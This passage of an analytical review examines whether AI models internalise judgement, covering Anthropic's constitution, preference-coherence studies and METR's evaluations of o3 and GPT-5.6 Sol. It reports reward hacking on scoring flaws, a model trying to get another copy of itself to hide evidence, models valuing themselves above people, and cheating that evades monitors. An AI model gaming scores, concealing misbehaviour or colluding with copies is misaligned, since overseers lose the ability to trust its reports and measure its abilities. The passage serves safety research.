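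The old constitution was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic now thinks that models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it well in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned only to keep functions short has nothing to guide it when splitting a function would make the program harder to follow, but it can work out what to do if it has also learned that other people will need to change the code. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable, and the new constitution keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

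This clearly states an aim to produce internalised judgement, but it isn't evidence that the training succeeds. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. A model trained this way could learn to care about what the constitution describes, or only to write responses that rank highly. Cantwell Smith would add that caring requires a commitment to the world, and that current systems lack it.

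### Where people still judge

When principles replace human labels, people still exercise judgement in writing the principles, deciding which should prevail when they conflict, and choosing the requests used in training. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmful answers but kept some other human feedback. One of its stated aims was to let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels, so a small group can now reword the principles and have a model relabel everything.

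Each human decision matters more when it shapes a principle that a model applies to every pair. If one rater among 500 has an odd dislike of first-person stories, and all the raters label equal numbers of pairs, the dislike affects at most 0.2% of the labels. If the same dislike gets into the principle, it can affect every comparison between a first-person story and another kind.

People also have to check the results. Developers who rely on a model's own report that its answers follow the constitution are relying on the judgement they are trying to test. They can use another model to check the answers, but that model needs checking too.

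### Preferences that become more coherent

Some evidence suggests that models have preferences of their own, rather than forming a new opinion for each question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

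They then checked whether a utility function could explain the choices. Their formula resembles the one used for reward models, but it gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives the model about a 73% chance of choosing the first. A model's choices are coherent when a single set of utilities fits them well.

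Larger models expressed more confident preferences and contradicted themselves less. A contradiction here is a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

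A low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices follow some stable order, but the order needn't be sensible. A model that always chose the outcome whose name came first in the alphabet would have no cycles. Coherent values can also be bad. Mazeika and colleagues found troubling preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above people.

These are also stated preferences. A model might give coherent answers by imitating a consistent speaker, just as a novelist can answer hundreds of questions as a miserly character without becoming miserly. A test of whether the model has internalised the judgement would need to check whether the same preferences predict what it does in a task when nobody has asked about them.

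Such answers may also be unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure how closely a model's values match those of a particular culture. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the design of the survey, whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations in these surveys, and argue that researchers should routinely check whether the results hold when they ask the questions differently.

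They studied cultural values, so their results don't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, who combined answers from several framings and both orders of the options. But averaging can hide instability, such as a position bias. A model's average preference may be coherent even though the order or wording of the options decides what it does each time, and a user usually asks only once.

### Shortcuts that models recognise as wrong

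METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that several models sometimes got high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. A model may exploit a flaw because it misunderstood the task, but that explanation is harder to accept in these cases than for early game-playing systems. Those systems had no information about what the objects in a game represented, so they couldn't have identified what their designers wanted.

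METR focused on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. After o3 planned one such shortcut, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were acceptable, so its judgement was sometimes wrong too.

METR also added instructions to one task, telling o3 either to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned shortcuts in most runs. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned shortcuts in 14 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. METR thinks o3 could probably tell the situation was artificial, and might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

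How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the setting. METR found shortcuts in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another. The second set's tasks were harder, and o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have made flaws easier to find or drawn its attention to the score. The low rate on the first set doesn't show that o3 was acting on its judgement there, because it may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

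People attempting METR's tasks could earn more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a way similar to o3. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did so. The comparison suggests a large difference between people and o3, but doesn't measure it exactly.

Unlike scores in training, o3's scores on METR's tasks didn't change its parameters, so no reward was at stake. METR explains the behaviour as a habit carried over from training, which had rewarded similar shortcuts. This makes the behaviour more worrying as evidence about internalised judgement, because o3 had apparently internalised the pursuit of a high score. o3 may also have treated the tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions were acceptable.

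Cases like these are consistent with Barnett's claim that models can say what people value, since o3 described the user's intention correctly. They also fit his critics' claim that a system can know what people value and still do something else. They leave open whether training can get models to act on what they know.

### When cheating changes the measurement

The problem had not gone away a year later. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

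| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Counting the shortcut as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

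The example shows why internalised judgement matters for measuring ability. A tester can read a model's failure as a sign of what it can't do only if they know it was trying to do the task as intended. Otherwise, the model may have been able to do the task but pursued the score instead.

GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious faults, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious ones. METR might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer obvious faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

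METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. It suggested instead using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, which removes a reason to cheat without teaching the model to hide its cheating.

### Separating judgement from score-seeking

A model that does good work when good work scores well could be following its judgement or the score. Researchers can learn more by separating the two:

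| Situation | If judgement guides the model | If it pursues the score |
|---|---|---|
| The score rewards the better work | It does the better work | It does the better work |
| The score rewards worse work | It does the better work, or points out the conflict | It does the worse work |
| Nobody mentions a score | It does the better work | It does whatever training used to reward |
| It believes nobody will check | Its work stays the same | Its work may get worse |

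These tests have to make the user's intention clear. If a user asks for the highest possible number and doesn't care how the model gets it, pursuing the number may be the right thing to do.

Researchers also need to check that the model is able to act on its judgement. A coding model might recognise good design before it can produce it, as Davidson and colleagues' models did with facts. Researchers could ask it to criticise and revise its own program. If it can fix the faults on request but keeps leaving them in when nobody asks, it has the judgement and the skill but isn't applying them.

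To separate value from approval, researchers could ask a model which of two stories is better and, in a separate conversation, which one raters would prefer. The two answers would usually match. When they differ, the researchers could ask the model to choose one of the stories for a reader, without mentioning raters or scores in the request. If it consistently chose the story it had called better, it would be acting on its own judgement, though that judgement could still be poor.

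A model that recognises a test can pass it but behave differently elsewhere. This is a practical problem, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its evaluation environment. Researchers could compare a model's work in tests with its work in ordinary use, and vary the wording to check that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network, which could help when a model's behaviour is ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues report that models form internal representations of utility and use them to rank outcomes and make choices. If so, the preferences exist inside the model and are not just a pattern that researchers have fitted to its answers.

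Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something, such as which story a model will call better, from the activity inside the network. But a probe meant to detect quality can detect approval instead. Suppose the better story is also the one raters prefer in 950 of 1,000 pairs. A probe that had found only a representation of approval would still identify the better story 95% of the time. To find out which it had detected, researchers would have to test it on the other 50 pairs.

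Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the model contains the information. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the model's internal activity. If strengthening a representation of good design made the model write better-designed programs, and weakening it made them worse, the representation would be helping to guide its work. If only the model's reviews of programs changed, it would be using the representation to judge programs but not to write them.

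The reasoning a model writes before it answers is easier to study. METR designed a classifier to find signs of cheating in this reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that o3 had been reasoning about how to exploit the scoring. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can make this evidence less reliable, because the model may learn to leave such reasoning out. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning.
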